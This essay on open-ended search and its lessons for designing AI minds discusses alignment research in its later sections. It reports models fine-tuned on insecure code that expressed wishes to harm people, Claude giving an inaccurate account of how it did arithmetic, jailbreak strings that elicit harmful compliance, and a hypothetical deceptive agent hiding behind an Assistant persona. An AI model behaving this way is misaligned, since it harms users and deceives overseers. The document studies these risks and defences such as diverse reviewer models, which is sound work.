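MAP-Elites stops finding new kinds of behaviour once its map is full. Evolution and human culture seem to have no such limit, and researchers call this property open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for a particular observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later product $T'$ that is harder to predict:

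$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict. For any $t'$ between $t$ and $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

White noise on a television fails this test. The observer soon learns how often each brightness occurs, and after that, later pictures are no harder to predict on average than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels, the pictures stay novel, but the observer can't use earlier channels to predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

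Some purely random processes still meet the definition. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right after each toss of a coin. The best prediction of its future position is its present one, and the mean squared error equals the number of tosses still to come before then. Later positions are always harder to predict, and each toss the observer sees makes a given future position easier to predict. The counter therefore passes both tests, although it does nothing interesting. Hughes and colleagues mention subtracting an estimate of unavoidable randomness from the error, which would exclude the counter.

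A system can also become too advanced for its observer to learn from. An average Go player can learn from AlphaZero's early versions, but its play eventually becomes too unusual to help the player improve. AlphaZero is then no longer open-ended for that player, though it may still be for an expert. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never have found it novel. So when people stop finding a system open-ended, the system may no longer be producing anything new, or it may have become too hard for them to follow.

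Even a system that passes the test may leave much of its space unexplored. Hughes and colleagues regard AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, but they cite the attacks on KataGo as a sign of such unexplored areas.

### Recent searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses variety to find higher-scoring programs. Language models propose changes to computer programs, an automatic test scores the results, and a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites keeps a range of good programs to build on. Like AlphaZero, the system needs a reliable score. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. DeepMind reported that on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

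In 2024, Akarsh Kumar, Chris Lu and others automated the search for artificial life, meaning simulations with lifelike behaviour. One of their searches covered cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Each rule has 18 yes/no entries, so there are $2^{18}$ = 262,144 rules, few enough to test them all. They used a model trained on captioned images to measure how much each simulation kept producing pictures unlike its earlier ones. The best-known rule, Conway's Game of Life, scored in the top 5%. This is some evidence that the measure matches human judgement, since people had singled out that rule decades earlier.

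Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute removed the score altogether in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. They simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents on grids of up to 1,024 × 1,024 squares. Each agent had a small neural network and had to collect water, energy and material for offspring. Agents that collected enough could copy themselves, and those that failed died. The networks changed only through random changes made during copying.

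Agents with a compass evolved to travel far inland for food and return to the water. Agents that could see nearby squares became better at foraging and attacking others. These behaviours appeared more reliably in larger worlds. John (2026) explains in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* that early accidents could wipe out useful behaviours in small worlds, whereas large populations had time to recover.

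The agents had no numerical objective, but the designers decided what survival required and which actions were possible. The designers reported behaviours that people know from animals, and a strategy that resembled nothing in nature would have been harder for them to notice. According to Lehman and Stanley, earlier worlds of this kind eventually stopped producing much that was new, and two million time steps are too few to tell whether a larger world would avoid this.

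### Choosing what counts as different

Every search for variety needs a way to tell behaviours apart. Lehman and Stanley tried several in their harder maze. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route instead of only the last one made no significant difference. But when they described each robot only by its final distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That measure treated a robot on a promising route the same as one stuck in a dead end at the same distance, so the search had no basis for keeping it.

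*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) points out that choosing a good description of behaviour often requires knowing which features matter for the task. This is awkward for a method intended for problems whose solutions nobody can foresee. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls choosing the description the most challenging part of novelty search and proposes letting people guide the search as it runs.

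A trained model can also judge what is different or interesting. The model in the artificial-life project had learned from pictures and captions made by people, so its standard of difference came partly from them. Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with models that can interpret images. They found that the human collection was more evocative and diverse, and that people made larger changes from one published picture to the next. By contrast, one car bred by the models descended from a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

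Earle and colleagues found it harder to measure what the models lacked. On a measure of how much the pictures differed visually, the models scored 0.614 in the standard set-up, and a random baseline scored 0.612. Making a quarter of the models' choices at random raised the score to 0.638. But random choices can make pictures differ more without making any of them worth looking at. The definition by Hughes and colleagues doesn't settle what counts as interesting either, because it leaves open which features the observer chooses to predict.

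The choice of descriptors can determine whether a search keeps a strange behaviour. The six-legged robot's elbow walk lasted because the researchers sorted gaits by foot contact, which gave it its own cell. If they had sorted gaits by direction and stride length, it would have competed with ordinary walking, and a faster gait would probably have replaced it before anyone saw it.

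## What follows for the design of artificial minds

People who design artificial minds have to choose training data, objectives and tests before anyone knows how large the space of competent behaviours is. Their choices therefore depend partly on what they believe about that space.

### If the space is large and training is hard to steer

In *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that engineers build a search for minds rather than the minds themselves. On her account, most combinations of a network's parameters don't work as minds, but several highly capable ones may exist, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters step by step until it reaches one of them. The engineers then have a capable system without knowing everything it can do.

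If intelligent behaviour can take many forms, designers can't predict what a system will do by imagining what a person would do in its place, a habit Yudkowsky warned against. Good performance in training also doesn't prove that the system has the intended goal. Designers have to either specify the behaviour they want exactly or check after training that the system has learned it.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that nobody can state an objective so completely that it excludes every harmful way of reaching it. A useful robot in a nursing home has to choose its own intermediate steps in situations nobody foresaw, so it needs autonomy, creativity and continual learning, but these abilities would also allow it to deceive or disobey. Minai would therefore settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is what we expect of well-behaved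 people and trained animals. That standard is more worrying for software than for people or animals, because a company can run millions of copies with the same fault.

Testing has limits that we can calculate. A system that fails in one situation in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests in a row. So passing all 3,000 is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but a system that people use a million times a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily. The tests must also resemble real use. The original CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the end of the level.

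This view relies too heavily on the size of the space. We can't predict where training will arrive by counting possible minds, and Elmore herself describes a search in which each step fits human data better. Training on human text is therefore very different from drawing a mind at random, although a system can fit human writing without working the way people do.

### If competent minds share their concepts

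The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives designers more reason for hope. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but we can predict its effect on its surroundings from little more than its temperature and pressure. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the physical world can be summarised in this way, that everyday human concepts such as "tree" are mostly such summaries, and that many different sorts of mind would learn roughly the same ones. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes a similar prediction about neural networks, but Wentworth's version also offers an account of which concepts minds should share.

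In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a proof that explains when one mind's concepts must be available to another. Suppose two thermometers in the same tank give the readings $X_1$ and $X_2$. Ana and Ben make the same predictions about the readings, but they explain them with different hidden quantities, $A$ and $B$. Ana's quantity accounts for everything the readings have in common, so once she knows $A$, one reading tells her nothing more about the other. Ben can work out his quantity from either reading alone. In symbols,

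$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid A) = P(X_1 \mid A)\,P(X_2 \mid A), \qquad B = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$$

Given $A$, the two readings are independent, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Ana's $A$ therefore determines Ben's $B$. If Ben's $B$ is the temperature, Ana's model must contain the temperature in some form, whatever she calls it. Real thermometers meet these conditions only roughly, but Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for small errors.

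The proof assumes that both minds predict the same observations. Minai expects artificial general intelligence to have senses and possible actions so unlike ours that we would usually share no framework with it for agreeing on values, just as we share none with other animals. This objection is weaker for language models, whose observations are mostly things people wrote, than for systems that learn from industrial sensors or genomes. A concept such as fairness may also be less like temperature than "tree" is, and designers care most about concepts like fairness.

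If the hypothesis is right, people could convey goals more easily, because the system would already have the concepts needed to state them. In 2022 Wentworth suggested that researchers could find the wanted concept and the planning component inside a network, then make the concept that component's target. This requires a planning component that can accept any target, and Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce one.

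Shared concepts don't imply shared goals. Two chess players have the same concept of checkmate, but each is trying to checkmate the other. A fraudster needs an accurate idea of what the victim trusts. Convergence on the same concepts would help a designer specify a system's goals, but it wouldn't make the system adopt those goals, and a system with bad goals could use the same concepts to pursue them more effectively.

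### If the training data decides where a system lands

Designers who think that training data largely determines what kind of mind they get can deliberately keep it close to human minds. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explain how this might work. They propose that a model that learns to predict text also learns to simulate the people and characters in it. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly deal with.

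On this account, a training example matters for what it implies about the character. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a request and $y$ the response that training encourages, a simple version of the idea is

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a model gives 99% probability to a helpful programmer and 1% to a saboteur. The programmer would put a security hole in a customer's code once in 1,000 times, and the saboteur half the time. One example of such code raises the saboteur's probability to about 83%. But if the customer had asked for faulty code to use in a lesson, both characters would probably have supplied it, and the saboteur's probability would stay near 1%.

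These figures are invented, but experiments show the same pattern. In 2025 Betley and others trained models to write insecure code, and in conversations unrelated to code the models then expressed a desire to harm people. When researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the broader change disappeared. In an earlier experiment, Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues think the strict version, in which training only revises these probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

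Developers already try to choose their models' character. In 2024 Anthropic described a method it calls character training. The model writes messages relevant to a desired trait, such as curiosity, then writes several replies that fit the trait and ranks them. Training on these rankings strengthens the trait. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take precedence.

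In January 2026 Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles for its model, Claude, with *Claude’s Constitution*, a long essay addressed to the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the principles to criticise and revise its responses during training. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text, and thinks encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable in itself.

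The essay mostly explains reasons instead of giving rules, because Anthropic has found that training on narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might generalise from that one behaviour to a character that protects itself first.

An artificial mind can stay close to human minds while differing from them in some respects. Claude may lack lasting memory and can run as many copies at once, and few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to write stories about AI systems that behave admirably in such situations and add them to the training data. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the early training text improved the finished assistant's behaviour, and adding descriptions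 of malign AI worsened it.

Anthropic doesn't rely on this approach alone. The company wants Claude not to undermine human oversight even if training fails to give it the intended values, and it sets a few absolute prohibitions. A designer who feared the large space of possible minds would take the same precautions.

### What may lie beneath a human-like surface

A mechanism very unlike a person might produce a human-like character and have tendencies that the character doesn't reveal. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. At the other, it works like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no aims. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to serve a goal that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

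Studies of networks' internal activity give the character account some support. In GPT-4o, Wang and others found a pattern that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour that follows training on bad examples. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and others found a direction in several models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and it was present before the models were trained as assistants. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from text may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may overestimate how common the inherited ones are.

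A system can describe its own workings incorrectly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The error is harmless here, but it shows why designers can't rely on a system's account of how it works.

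Models also behave in ways that no character would. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer twice when someone asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues compare the model in these cases to an author who writes a character badly because they are drunk or have muddled instructions. The comparison is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute, since almost any strange behaviour could be explained as bad writing.

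In one experiment, the prompt had a user toss a coin to decide between a task that Claude prefers and a harmful one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's own words. It wrote that the coin had landed on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time, and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants, the model before assistant training typically gave the two sides about equal probability. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This counts against the model being a neutral simulator, though the preferences were the Assistant character's familiar ones and not those of an alien.

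The balance could change with more reward training. AlphaZero learned to pursue wins without drawing on any human character, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need one. Marks and colleagues say that their model's predictions didn't seem to become less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this stage of training. This is only an impression, though, and they expect that further expansion could weaken the model. A clear test would be to look for harmful behaviour that becomes more common with reward training and doesn't resemble anything a person or fictional character would do.

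### Variety as a safety choice

If every developer stays near the same human-like character, their systems may become very similar. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that the published constitution, and much discussion of it, will end up in the training data of later models, including those of other companies. Earlier chatbots already seem to influence the characters that newer ones adopt.

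Similar systems are poor checks on one another because they tend to make the same mistakes, and language models already share many of theirs. Suppose two models review an agent's actions, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of the harmful actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10% still get through, as they would with one reviewer.

But variety can also increase risk. Suppose each separately designed system has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If everyone uses one design, there is a 1% chance that every copy has the flaw. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%, while the chance that most of them are falls to about two in ten billion. Variety therefore makes harm much less likely if most systems must fail together to cause it, but much more likely if a single flawed system is enough.

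Because open-ended search produces systems that keep getting harder to predict, designers can't test everything in advance. They may also lose a way to check these systems for deception. Marks and colleagues expect researchers to be able to recognise deception inside a human-like model by comparing it with how the model represents deceptive people in text. A system that hadn't learned from human text would have no such representations to compare.

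Designers can reduce these drawbacks by varying the systems that review actions rather than those that take them. A reviewer that can only raise an alarm does limited damage if it has a strange flaw, and being strange may help it notice problems that a more human-like model overlooks. A very strange reviewer might raise so many false alarms that people stop reading them, so it would still need testing on known cases.

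### Whether to make unfamiliar minds at all

Even a safe mind may have interests of its own. The biologist Michael Levin argues in *The Space Of Possible Minds* (2024) that people should learn to live well among many kinds of intelligence. He points out that each of us began as a single cell and became a thinking person without crossing a sharp line. In his view, our cells and organs also solve problems, but we hardly notice because they don't act in the space we move around in. He expects engineered organisms, people with brain implants and embodied AI to arrive whether or not we are ready.

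Levin warns that people may form attachments to objects that only seem to have minds, or may care only for their own kind. He considers the second mistake worse because it has led to so much cruelty. He thinks that asking whether something is like a human mind tells us neither how dangerous it is nor what we owe it. In *Artificial Intelligences*, Levin (2025) argues that humans can't flourish without appreciating the space of possible beings. The science writer Philip Ball also wants to stop treating the human mind as the standard, partly because that standard encourages people to see AI as more human than it is.

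The case for restraint starts with how hard it may be to judge an artificial mind's interests. We attribute feelings to animals because their behaviour and nervous systems resemble ours. If a mind resembled us in neither respect, we wouldn't know whether pausing it harmed it or training it hurt. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have proposed that developers make only systems that are clearly tools or that clearly deserve moral consideration. When a system's moral status is unclear, we may sacrifice people's interests for nothing by giving it rights it doesn't need, or do a great wrong on a large scale by denying it rights it does need.

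Existing models may break this rule, since Anthropic calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. The company has promised to preserve the parameters of the models it releases and to interview them before retiring them. It also concedes that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

Making artificial minds human-like doesn't solve the problem of judging their interests, because what they say about themselves may be copied from human writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a statement that it is distressed might be copied in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* warns that talk of Claude's wellbeing could affect users who already believe chatbots are conscious. Marks and colleagues nevertheless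 advise developers to generally treat the Assistant as if it had moral status, because a model that simulates a mistreated character may also simulate the character's resentment, whether or not the Assistant has moral status.

Levin's argument is more convincing about how to treat unfamiliar minds than about whether to make them. Someone can accept duties to every mind that exists, however strange, and still decline to create more until we understand them better. Levin says the best long-term outcome he could hope for is that compassionate, creative agents with meaningful lives replace humanity. Anyone who agreed would first need a way to tell such agents from convincing imitations, and we don't have one yet.

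### Choosing how to build a research assistant

A laboratory that wants an assistant to propose new battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge inside a battery, has to make many of these choices on a small scale. Suppose it can test 200 candidates a year.

| Belief about the space | Training that suits it | What happens if the belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good electrolytes resemble known ones | Imitation of chemists' past choices | The assistant never proposes the best candidates |
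| They may be anywhere, but a simulator can score them reliably | Reward from the simulator | The assistant finds errors in the simulator |
| They are varied, and the route to them passes through poor ones | Open-ended search | The laboratory wastes its tests on oddities |

If 5% of the imitator's proposals succeed and 0.5% of the open-ended search's do, the laboratory can expect ten modest improvements a year from the imitator or one success from the search. The search is then worthwhile only if its typical success is worth more than ten of the imitator's. A designer may find that plausible if they think chemists have kept to one small region out of habit, as Go professionals did before move 37, but won't if they think chemistry itself confines good electrolytes to that region.

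Reward looks better than either, as long as the simulator is accurate. But if the simulator greatly overrates one molecule in 10,000 and the assistant screens 10 million, about 1,000 will be overrated, enough to fill all 200 places on the test list and leave out every real improvement. The designer has to believe that such errors are extremely rare, or check the leading candidates by another method.

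The laboratory must also decide what sort of system will order chemicals and run the equipment. It can give that job to a language model with a familiar character and use a separate search program only to propose molecules. A strange molecule is much easier to contain than a strange agent, because a chemist can review it before anyone makes it. A designer who believes that useful molecules are widely scattered can therefore still keep the behaviour of the system that runs the equipment close to a human's.

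A trial can help a designer who is unsure about the molecules. If the laboratory gives 40 of its tests to the open-ended search, all 40 will fail about 82% of the time if the true success rate is 0.5%, and about 13% of the time if it is 5%. Forty failures are roughly six times as likely under the lower rate, which is a good reason to shift tests back to the imitator but not to give up on the search entirely.
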